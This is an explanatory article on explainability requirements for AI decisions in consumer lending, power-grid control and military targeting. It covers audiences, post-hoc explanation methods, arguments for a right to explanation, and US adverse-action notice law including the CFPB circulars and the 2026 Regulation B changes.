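# Explainability requirements for AI in lending, critical utilities and military command

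## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainability requirements oblige an organisation to account for what its artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide or recommend. They apply to lenders, armed forces and the operators of power, water and nuclear plants. An explanation here is an account, made for a named audience, of why a system gave a particular output or how it works in general. The definition includes the audience because an account that helps one reader can be useless to another. Three invented cases show how much readers' needs differ.

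### A borrower, a grid operator and an officer

A woman applies online for a car loan, and the bank's credit model refuses her within seconds. She needs to know what counted against her, though the explanation can come by letter a week later if she still has time to act on it. *What goes into an explanation?*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists two things someone in her position can do with the reasons: challenge the decision, or change her behaviour to get a better result next time. She might find a mistake in her credit file, or she might find that the bank was right, pay down a debt and apply again.

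Suppose software in a control room forecasts an overload on one transmission line and recommends moving power to another. The operator has perhaps ten minutes to accept the advice, refuse it, take a smaller step or call a power station. He needs reasons he can check against his own screens: which line is at risk, which reading the forecast is based on, how heavy a load the software expects, and what the second line will carry after the switch. An explanation that arrives the next morning may help an investigator, but it is too late to help the operator decide.

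Suppose a military decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides, puts a building at the top of a list of targets. The officer in charge can approve the strike, refuse it, or wait and ask for another look. She may have hours to decide or less than a minute. She needs to know which sensors or reports the recommendation is based on, how old that information is, and what innocent activity could produce the same pattern. If she approves the strike, she will have to answer for the order, so she needs the explanation before she decides and again at an inquiry, perhaps a year later.

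A borrower reads the explanation after someone else has made the decision. A utility operator or military officer reads it before deciding, so the explanation is part of the safety arrangements. People tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and an explanation that makes a bad recommendation seem sensible could worsen this.

### Models, features and training

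A model is a calculation that turns facts about a case into an output such as a score, a forecast or a ranking. Each fact, such as an applicant's income or the temperature of a power line, is called an input feature. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of past examples as closely as possible. The resulting rule is hard to explain largely because nobody wrote it by hand.

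Some models are still easy to read. Suppose the borrower's bank uses a scorecard that starts every applicant at 500 points. At least five years with the same employer adds 60, a missed payment in the past year subtracts 40, and debts above 40 percent of income subtract 50. The bank lends to applicants who score 480 or more. The borrower has held her job for six years, missed one payment and has debts above the 40 percent limit, so she scores 470 and the bank refuses her.

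Those rules, set out in full, are a global explanation because they describe how the model treats everyone. The sum that ends in 470 is a local explanation because it covers a single output. In financial regulation, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Managing explanations* that global explanations mostly concern the people who build, check and regulate models, while a customer whose application was refused wants a local one. For example, a bank may truthfully report that missed payments weigh heavily across all its applicants, but an applicant who has never missed a payment learns nothing from this about her own refusal.

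*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a local explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. A reader can quickly answer all three from the scorecard. Without the missed payment, the borrower would have scored 510 points and got the loan, as does a neighbour with the same job and debts but a clean record.

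### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output, so it needs no separate explanation. A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow directly, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, calls the complex kind an "opaque box" and the secret kind a "closed box". If the bank publishes a secret scorecard, anyone can read it, but a neural network with millions of parameters is as hard to follow after publication as before.

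For a model of that kind, an organisation must use post-hoc explanation, in which a second method explains the model's output after it has been produced. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), note that these methods often need no knowledge of the model's internal workings, as long as they can give it chosen inputs and observe the outputs. Two forms are common in lending. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output, and a counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change.

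A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. ISO/IEC distinguishes a rationale, which identifies something that affected the decision, from a justification, which identifies something that would have been sufficient for the decision, whether or not it affected it. Suppose the officer's system ranked the building first because its address appears on an old list, but the explanation on her screen is that vehicles come and go at night. The vehicles might justify a closer look, but they had nothing to do with the ranking, and an officer who knew about the list would probably have asked how old it was. ISO/IEC counts both rationales and justifications as explanations, so a supplier can meet the definition with either.

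Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank can correctly refuse an applicant but give her a false reason. A true explanation of a wrong recommendation may be especially valuable to a grid operator, because it can lead him to a broken sensor.

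Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among the bodies that regulate finance. They use "interpretability" for how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far a person can be told why the model gave an output. They note that a 2023 NIST document nearly reverses these definitions. ISO/IEC uses "explainability" for both. Anyone complying with an explainability requirement therefore has to find out which sense its drafters meant.

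### Source code, records and accuracy figures

Organisations sometimes offer other things when people ask for an explanation. Each has its uses, and none of them does the same job.

A bank could publish all of its lending software's code, and a borrower might still not understand its decision. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) explains that what code does depends on inputs and operating conditions that the code does not contain. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. For example, in the software that the social network X released, one factor lowers the rank of posts from accounts a viewer does not follow. The code gives its default value as 0.75, but the live service may use a different one, so a reader of the code cannot tell how much the factor affects the ranking.

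An AI decision can also be explained without disclosing how the system works. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this to human decisions, noting that a loan officer can explain a decision without providing a map of their neurons. An investigator can submit the same application twice with one fact changed and see whether the result changes, without the lender revealing its trade secrets. This works less well when the inputs are thousands of pixels, because someone must first translate them into terms a person would recognise.

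Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure can be partial, and that different audiences should receive different information. A description of the training data, or of the objective the designers set, can help people scrutinize a model that nobody can follow step by step. For a power company or an army, the choice of audience also affects security, because details that help an inspector could help an attacker.

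Traceability means having records that let someone reconstruct which data, model version and person produced a decision. Engineers have older and broader definitions, and *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes two of them. One, from a software standard, is about the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements and tests. NIST's definition concerns tracing an action to the entity on whose behalf a system takes it. *Decision Provenance* (2018) extends the idea to the whole chain from a decision's inputs to its later effects.

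A perfect log of the officer's case might show that version 4.2 of the software ranked the building first at 14:02, using images from that morning, and that she approved the strike at 14:09. It would not show why the software ranked the building first. Without the log, though, nobody could find out later, because there would be nothing to rerun. People can usually give some account of a decision afterwards, even an unreliable one, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems keep no such information unless their designers arrange for it. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to keep records before anything goes wrong. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) describes an "unwitting" opacity, in which records are missing because the people responsible never thought to keep them, rather than because anyone wanted to conceal something.

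Proof that a model is accurate does not explain an individual decision. If a credit model predicts correctly for 95 applicants in 100, that is a good reason to use it, but it does not answer the borrower, who may be one of the other five. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that performance statistics cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision. They also note that aggregate data can show some kinds of discrimination that no single explanation would reveal. An organisation that has to answer for both individual cases and overall conduct will need both explanations and statistics.

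### Who can use which explanation

Four audiences recur in lending, infrastructure and military work. One of them, the internal validator, does not appear in the three cases. Validators check, independently of the people who built a model, that it is sound and fit for its use.

| Audience | What the audience can do | Explanation it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Correct an error, contest the decision, change their circumstances | Local and in plain words, naming the few factors that decided the case |
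| Operator or commander | Accept, refuse or delay before acting | Local and brief, in time to act, with evidence to check against other sources |
| Internal validator | Approve, restrict or reject the model | Global and technical, with access to data, parameters and test results |
| Outside supervisor or court | Demand changes, assign responsibility | For a supervisor, a global account with documentation; for a court, a local account of the disputed decision, with records |

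A longer explanation is not always better. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which states an instruction and a brief reason but leaves out what led the forecasters to issue it. That is enough for someone who has to reach a cellar. The grid operator needs somewhat more, including a signal that conditions have moved outside those the software was designed for, because a fluent explanation from a model working outside its limits may be more dangerous than none. A borrower would hardly think to ask for such a signal, but Phillips and colleagues treat it as a basic property of an explainable system.

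The top row of the table also has a gap in the military case, because the affected people, those in or near the building, will get no explanation before the strike and quite possibly none after it. Explanation can protect them only through the officer's understanding and a later inquiry, so both matter far more than a lender's explanation does.

### Kinds of requirement

Demands on an organisation to explain AI decisions come from several sources and differ in force. Binding law is the strongest because a court or regulator can enforce it even if the organisation never agreed to it.

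Supervisory guidance sets out what a regulator expects. In the United States, *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, a 2021 rule from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, confirms that guidance does not have the force and effect of law. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is a current example of such guidance. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), a bank will not draw criticism solely for departing from it, but will if its risk management is poor enough to lead to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Banks still have good reason to read guidance closely, because the regulators that issue it also examine them. In Britain, *Explaining AI in practice*, from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, sets out good practice but is not a statutory code.

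Technical standards such as the ISO/IEC specification are voluntary, but they can become obligatory when a law or contract refers to them. Contracts matter here because many lenders, utilities and armed forces buy their models, and a supplier may be reluctant to explain a product it considers a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg cite the argument that governments can write disclosure into their contracts with AI suppliers. A buyer whose contract omits disclosure may have to give other people an explanation that it has no right to get from the supplier.

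Internal policy is the easiest kind of requirement to change, because the organisation that wrote it can rewrite it. How binding it is depends on the organisation. A bank's policy on model approval may only be good practice, while an armed force's own directive binds everyone under its command.

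## Deciding what the explanation is for

An organisation can be required to explain its AI decisions without knowing what the explanations should achieve. This matters because a letter that helps a refused borrower repair her credit file may do nothing to expose a lender that discriminates, and neither purpose has much to do with keeping a power grid running. The four main arguments for demanding explanations each support a different kind, and each has at least one premise that critics reject.

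### Contesting a decision or doing better next time

1. Institutions that people cannot realistically avoid make decisions that seriously affect their lives, and some of those decisions are wrong.
2. A person can correct a wrong decision, or change her behaviour to get a better one, only if she knows the grounds for it.
3. The institution can tell her the grounds at a tolerable cost.
4. Therefore the institution owes her an explanation.

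In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a version of this argument based on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is the ability to make their case to decision-makers, hold them to account for mistakes and plan around their rules. One of her examples is a scoring model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

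The argument fits the borrower well. If she never missed the payment that cost her the loan, she can dispute the entry. If she did miss it, she can wait until the missed payment is more than a year old and apply again with a passing score. She therefore needs a local explanation, ideally with a counterfactual.

One objection to premise 2 is that evidence of wrongdoing may be enough without an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have known they had anything to complain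 about, because a non-expert can rarely tell why an employer's use of some factor is objectionable.

Premise 3 raises the question of how difficult and expensive explanations are to provide. A simple explanation may be too crude to help, a detailed one may be too hard to follow, and tailoring one to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh therefore thinks institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts to help them use it, much as caseworkers help people claim welfare. She points to an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Seasonal workers received debt notices for fortnights in which they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

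That works when people can apply the rule themselves. The borrower could apply a scorecard, but if the model combined hundreds of inputs, she would still need the bank to tell her which ones counted against her.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that requiring explanations to be both true and checkable makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may support such a right in particular settings. The loss of accuracy is probably a bigger problem for hiring than for consumer lending, since a lender at least knows what it is trying to predict.

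### Deterring discrimination

1. A lender that never has to give reasons can refuse people because of their race or sex with little risk that anyone will notice.
2. A lender that must give reasons has to admit the forbidden ground or state a false one, and outsiders can check what it states.
3. The risk of exposure leads lenders to drop forbidden grounds.
4. Therefore a duty to give reasons reduces discrimination.

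This was one of the US Congress's aims in requiring lenders to explain refusals. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe how such a duty can check power. Even a false reason commits the decision-maker to something that others can examine, and having to write a reason down can make a person stop and think. They argue by analogy, for example with the prosecutor's burden of proof in a criminal trial, so the size of the effect on lenders remains an open question.

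Maya Krishnan's 2020 objection mainly challenges premise 2. She argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, and that there are often better ways to achieve them. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) summarises her as arguing that the distribution of a model's outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers can reduce it with techniques that do not require anyone to understand the model.

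The scorecard supports her point. It gives 60 points for five years with the same employer. Suppose that women in the bank's area more often leave a job to raise children, so fewer of them earn those points. Every woman refused on this ground gets a true and innocent-looking reason, and she can't see from her own letter the pattern that a comparison of approval rates would reveal. In hiring, US regulators use a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. By the same rule, a bank that approves 60 percent of men and 42 percent of women would be suspect, because the ratio is 70 percent.

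The figures cannot settle whether the bank should keep the rule, however. Someone has to say why length of employment matters to repayment, and whether another measure would predict it as well with less harm to women. Vredenburgh notes that US employment discrimination law works in this order, with a statistical pattern first and a demand for justification afterwards. Babic and colleagues would also ask for a justification, by which they mean reasons that make a decision a good one, whatever process produced it. (This is more demanding than ISO/IEC's use of the word.)

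Krishnan's objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on letters to individual applicants. To deter discrimination, a lender's supervisor needs approval rates by group, a global explanation of the model, and a justification for each input that produces a disparity.

### Catching a wrong output before acting

1. Every model is sometimes wrong, and acting on a wrong output can do serious harm.
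2. A person who can see the grounds for an output can sometimes tell that it is wrong.
3. That person has the time and authority to refuse it.
4. Therefore explaining outputs to the person in charge, before anyone acts on them, prevents some harm.

Buijsman gives an example of the kind of error premise 2 is about. Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. A driver who saw "traffic light ahead" on the screen could spot the mistake just by looking up.

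The grid operator is in a similar position if the software shows him which reading its forecast depends on. Suppose one sensor on a line reads 95°C on a cold morning, while others along the same line read 20°C. He can conclude that the sensor is broken and not reroute the power. For this he needs a local explanation that identifies the inputs behind the forecast.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London questions whether such explanations are worth having if they make the model less accurate. He argues that doctors have often relied on effective treatments without knowing why they work. Paracetamol, an example from Babic and colleagues, has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how. Doctors trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. London concludes that where people know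 little about underlying causes, putting explainability ahead of accuracy can hurt patients, who may go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

Suppose an opaque forecasting model is wrong 20 times in 1,000 and an interpretable one is wrong 50 times. Even if operators catch none of the opaque model's errors, the interpretable model does better only if they catch more than 30 of its 50 errors without rejecting many correct forecasts.

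But explainability may not require giving up accuracy. Buijsman reports that empirical studies have found no clear inverse relation between the two, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using interpretable models from the start. London's conclusion also applies only to fields where causal knowledge is lacking. Engineers understand very well how current heats a power line, so an operator can check an explanation against that knowledge, while a doctor prescribing paracetamol has little comparable knowledge of how the drug works.

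Buijsman replies that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually decides how to act on its output. He cites experiments in which people with accurate advice decided no better than people without it, or even worse. This is a good reason not to judge a control room by its software's accuracy alone. However, it does not show that explanations would fix the problem, and Buijsman accepts that those available now typically fall short.

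A simpler alternative is to check the output itself. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) separates outputs that people can verify independently from those they cannot. A biopsy can show whether software was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no test can confirm that it picked the best candidate for a job. Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value in either case, partly because nobody can tell how well they reflect what the model did. The operator's overload forecast does not fit neatly into either category. Waiting will show whether the forecast was right, but by then it is too late to prevent the overload. Beforehand, the operator can only check the inputs or get a second forecast.

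### Holding someone responsible

1. When an order does serious harm, someone should answer for it.
2. It is fair to blame the person who gave the order only if she could have known the grounds for it and could have refused to give it.
3. If software supplied the grounds, she can know them only through an explanation.
4. Therefore she needs an explanation before she gives the order.

In the military case, the officer has to know in advance what kinds of data the system uses and where it tends to fail. She can get this global explanation in training. She also needs a local explanation before she approves a particular strike, and an inquiry will later need records of what she saw.

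Premise 2 needs some care, because a missing explanation does not automatically excuse her. If she had hours to decide and approved the strike without asking why the building was on the list, she chose to act without knowing the reasons and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. If she had 40 seconds and standing instructions to follow the system, much of the blame belongs to whoever put her in that position, and giving her an explanation she has no time to read does not change that.

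Critics can also reject premise 3, because the officer may have her own grounds for the strike. Babic and colleagues compare the review of an AI decision to an appeal. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what really motivated the ruling. Buijsman similarly argues that an organisation can use an opaque system for a serious decision if people can explain the decision without referring to how the system works. On this view, the officer can answer for the strike if surveillance and other reports would have justified it without the software.

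This is a sensible way to design her job, but her grounds for the strike may not be independent of the ranking. Suppose again that the software ranked the building first because its address was on an old list. If the analysts who wrote the supporting report took the address from the same list, her grounds and the ranking share a source. She can discover this only if someone tells her what the ranking was based on. The ranking also determined which buildings she examined closely and which she never looked at, and her own reasons for the strike cannot explain that selection.

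### The double-standard objection

A broader objection is that people cannot meet the standard either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that human decision-makers are often unaware of their own biases and invent reasons afterwards. A judge's written reasons can conceal motives the judge is barely aware of, and a loan officer may favour an applicant for being well dressed. If the officer in the military case acted on an experienced analyst's hunch, few people would say that her inability to inspect the analyst's brain made it unfair to hold her responsible.

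In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument. Its first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and its second is that, if so, it is a mistake to think opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. Human opacity has done a good deal of harm in lending and in war, which could equally be a reason to demand more transparency from people.

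Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation. They oppose requiring access to a model's inner workings, which they think would provide more detail than anyone needs to judge a decision. They would accept a list of the factors that counted and their weights, or a statement of what would have changed the result. A borrower could use either. Their objection also leaves Vredenburgh's argument largely intact, because she asks for explanations from opaque human bureaucracies too.

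A common reply to the objection is that one model repeats its error across millions of cases. Suppose a lender's model handles 2 million applications a year and wrongly refuses 1 in 100, or 20,000, because it treats parental leave as unemployment. A loan officer with the same misconception who handles 1,000 applications would wrongly refuse 10, and some of those applicants might succeed with another officer.

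Zerilli and colleagues are not persuaded by this reply. They point out that a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and that an official who can deploy the armed forces affects far more people than those who receive the orders. In their view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. That is reasonable, but it supports most of the reply, since a model used on 2 million people has high stakes by any measure.

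Repetition also affects who should get the explanation. One investigator who finds the parental leave error can fix all 20,000 refusals, whereas correcting one loan officer's misconception helps 10 people. A lender can also test its model on thousands of cases before using it on anyone, which is hard to do with a person. Scale is therefore a strong reason to give validators and supervisors a thorough explanation of the model, but a weaker reason to give each applicant a longer letter.

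### When another safeguard works better

An organisation can sometimes achieve its purpose more cheaply or reliably without an explanation. Testing is the obvious choice when the aim is to reduce errors and the model will work under conditions like those of the test. If software makes a forecast every five minutes in ordinary weather, a year of results is better evidence of safety than an explanation of each forecast. Those results are a less reliable guide to how the software will perform in a once-in-a-century storm, because the test data may contain nothing like it.

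A quick appeal to someone who can reverse the refusal may help a borrower who mainly wants the loan more than a list of factors would. But she still needs some idea of why she was refused. Vredenburgh observes that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that such a process does little for people who do not know whether they should appeal. Babic and colleagues suggest that for decisions of middling importance, institutions could give reasons only to those who request them. They would not expect reasons for each trade in high-speed financial markets.

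Physical limits are useful where nobody has time to think. A protective relay disconnects a power line at a set load even if the forecast was wrong or the operator didn't understand it. But the limit has to be set correctly, and disconnecting one line can push load onto others, so the relay protects the equipment better than it protects the customers.

Insurance serves a different purpose, compensation, and can pay a business for production lost in a power cut before anyone establishes why the software failed. It does not prevent the next failure, and it is inadequate redress for a wrongful death.

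The case for explanation is probably strongest where a system acts alone, because no person is there to catch its mistakes. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds compelling grounds against using autonomous black boxes in medicine, but does not extend that conclusion to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

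### A procedure for stating the purpose

An organisation should state what an explanation is for before it chooses a model or an explanation method. It can do this in four steps, and the grid operator's case shows what the answers might look like.

1. **Name the purpose.** "To stop operators from acting on faulty forecasts" is a purpose. "Transparency" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the organisation had achieved it. If there are two purposes, write them down separately, since they may need two explanations.
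2. **Name the user.** Give the person's job, knowledge and available time. Here it is the operator on shift, who knows the network well and has ten minutes.
3. **Name the action that the explanation must enable.** The operator can refuse the switch, take a smaller step or call a power station. If the user has no power to do anything differently, choose another user or another safeguard.
4. **Name the evidence that it does.** Decide in advance what result would count as success. For example, operators in a simulator who see the explanation should reject more faulty recommendations than operators who see only the recommendation, without rejecting more of the sound ones. Run the same comparison against a cheaper safeguard, such as a second sensor, and use that instead if it does as well.

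## Finding what a US lender must tell a refused applicant

Congress answered most of those questions for US credit refusals in the 1970s. The user is the applicant, who receives the explanation in an adverse action notice, the statement of reasons that a lender must provide when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. The lender still has to work out when a notice is required and what it must contain.

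Two federal statutes apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit reports and requires lenders to disclose when a report counted against someone. The detailed rules under the ECOA are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011.

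### What counts as adverse action

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) lists the main kinds of adverse action: refusing an application, closing an existing account, worsening an account's terms and refusing to raise a credit limit. The lender does not have to use the words "adverse action" in its letter, and it does not have to notify someone who expressly withdraws her application.

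A lender can refuse an applicant before she fills in a form. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the notice rules, distinguishes an inquiry from an application by what the lender does. A bank that tells a customer which mortgages she could qualify for is answering an inquiry. If it looks at her record and tells her it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy, it has refused an application and owes her a notice.

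Car loans often go through a dealer, who may send one application to several lenders. If several lenders refuse, they can share a single notice, but they must identify which lenders relied on each reason in it. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a federal appeals court applied the duty to notify refused applicants to a dealer that decided on its own not to send a customer's application to any lender.

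Suppose a borrower asks for $20,000 and the bank makes a counteroffer of $12,000. If she turns it down, the bank must send her a notice within 90 days of making it. If she accepts, the ECOA gives her no right to learn why the bank would not lend her the rest. This gap matters more as lenders use models to set the size and price of loans as well as to refuse them.

### Specific reasons

Under the ECOA, a statement of reasons is valid only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action. The statute's text is on govinfo, the US government's publications site. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the CFPB publishes, requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must be in writing and include the lender's name and address, the ECOA's ban on discrimination and the federal agency responsible for the lender.

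The lender can give the reasons in this notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to reply, so an applicant who asks on the last day could get the reasons four months after applying. Giving reasons only on request saves paper, but applicants who don't suspect a mistake are the least likely to ask.

Regulation B requires the statement to give the principal reasons, meaning the factors that counted most against the applicant. Citing the lender's internal policies or reporting that she failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. The bank therefore cannot simply tell the borrower that she scored 470 and needed 480, because she would not learn which factors lowered her score.

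The official interpretations go further, and several of their rules matter a great deal for AI models:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- It must disclose a factor even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car.
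- No fixed number of reasons applies, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender using a scorecard with three factors can easily meet all of these rules. The principal reasons are much less obvious when a model combines 300 inputs that each moved the score slightly. The interpretations allow more than one way of choosing them, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants.

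They also cover decisions that a model and a person make together. If the borrower passes the model and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model had scored the same facts. If her score neither passes nor fails her and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both. A lender that adds human review to its model therefore needs a record of what the reviewer looked at.

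A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which makes the notice much less informative. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that a short stay is worse than a long one, but "number of accounts" is harder to interpret because a lender might think an applicant had too many or too few.

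### What Congress wanted the reasons to do

Congress seems to have wanted fuller reasons when it added the duty to give them in 1976. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives as examples a short residence in the area, a recent change of employment and an already over-extended financial situation. Each example identifies both the factor the lender considered and what was wrong with it.

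In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court described the aims of the notices as the "twin goals of consumer protection and education". It found the reason "credit references are insufficient" too vague to serve those goals. The education goal is close to Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy. Congress also expected the notices to improve competition between lenders.

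The courts largely used "consumer protection" to mean preventing discrimination. *Treadway* repeats the reasoning in *Fischl* that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. This deterrence argument, discussed in the previous section, is a prediction about lenders' behaviour. The education goal does not depend on that prediction, because a borrower can use an accurate reason even if the duty to give it does not deter any lender from discriminating.

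### Key factors in a credit score

The FCRA and the ECOA have different purposes, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* points out. But the FCRA disclosure is easy to confuse with the ECOA's statement of reasons, partly because both often arrive in the same letter. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) revised the model notices so that lenders could use them to comply with both laws.

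The FCRA duty applies when a lender bases adverse action wholly or partly on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit.

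Those key factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. Suppose a lender's model combines a credit bureau's score with income and length of employment, and refuses a man mainly because he started his job two months ago. The key factors in his bureau score are high card balances and a short credit history. If the refusal letter lists only those, he may spend a year paying down his cards when he would have done better to wait and reapply.

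The official interpretations therefore state that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. When a lender relies on information from another third party, however, the FCRA requires it to disclose the nature of that information. Commentary quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Adverse Action Notices and Disclosures* accepts that a reason such as "unable to verify employment" also meets this requirement if it is specific enough for the ECOA.

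### The two circulars on complex models

None of these rules was written with machine learning in mind, and lenders could reasonably wonder what to do if they could not identify the reasons for a model's decision. The CFPB answered in Circular 2022-03 that the duty is the same for every technology. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

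The circular allowed a lender to use a black-box model as long as the lender could still explain refusals accurately. In a footnote, the CFPB describes post-hoc explanations as approximations of the model. Lenders must be able to check that these approximations are accurate, and the CFPB warns that this may be impossible with less interpretable models.

Regulation B comes with ten sample forms, and the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* explains that four of them are for notifying applicants of adverse action. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in these forms when none of those reasons accurately described the real one, even if the real reason would surprise the applicant. For example, if a model marks someone down for frequent payments to betting sites, the lender has to mention those payments in the letter,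 and ticking "unsatisfactory bank references" would not be enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars had set out how the agency read the existing law. Withdrawing them removed that reading but left the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretations as they were. Most of what the circulars required is therefore still required:

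| Point in the circulars | Text still in force |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific | The ECOA and section 1002.9 of Regulation B |
| Reasons must be factors the lender actually used | Official interpretations of section 1002.9 |
| Ticking the closest reason on a checklist is not enough | Appendix C to Regulation B |
| A model's complexity is no defence | No express statement, but no exception for complex models either |
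| Lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations | No express statement |

A lender that argued today that its model was too complex to explain would have a weak case. The duty to describe accurately the factors behind a refusal has no exception for lenders that cannot identify them, and a court could reach the CFPB's conclusion from the regulation alone.

The withdrawal matters most for the last row. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not specify how lenders should test a post-hoc method or how close an approximation has to be. Banks also have to consider their supervisors' guidance on model risk, but lenders outside the banking system may now have little official direction on this point.

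### Discriminatory effects after July 2026

The next change, to discrimination law, affects what a truthful notice can expose. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", or disparate impact, under which a neutral lending rule could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no legitimate justification for it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

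The new text of the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* makes a neutral criterion unlawful only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already told Congress in the spring that it was no longer using disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

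The CFPB's legal argument is mainly about the ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under some other anti-discrimination laws, paying particular attention to whether those laws contain language about effects. The CFPB finds no such language in the ECOA, and the Court has never ruled on whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

The best evidence against the CFPB's reading is in the legislative history that the agency itself quotes. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and it pointed to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the Supreme Court's leading employment case on disparate impact, as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, sides with the critics in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

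The outcome is hard to predict because one side can cite the statute's wording and the other can cite a clear statement of its drafters' intent. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

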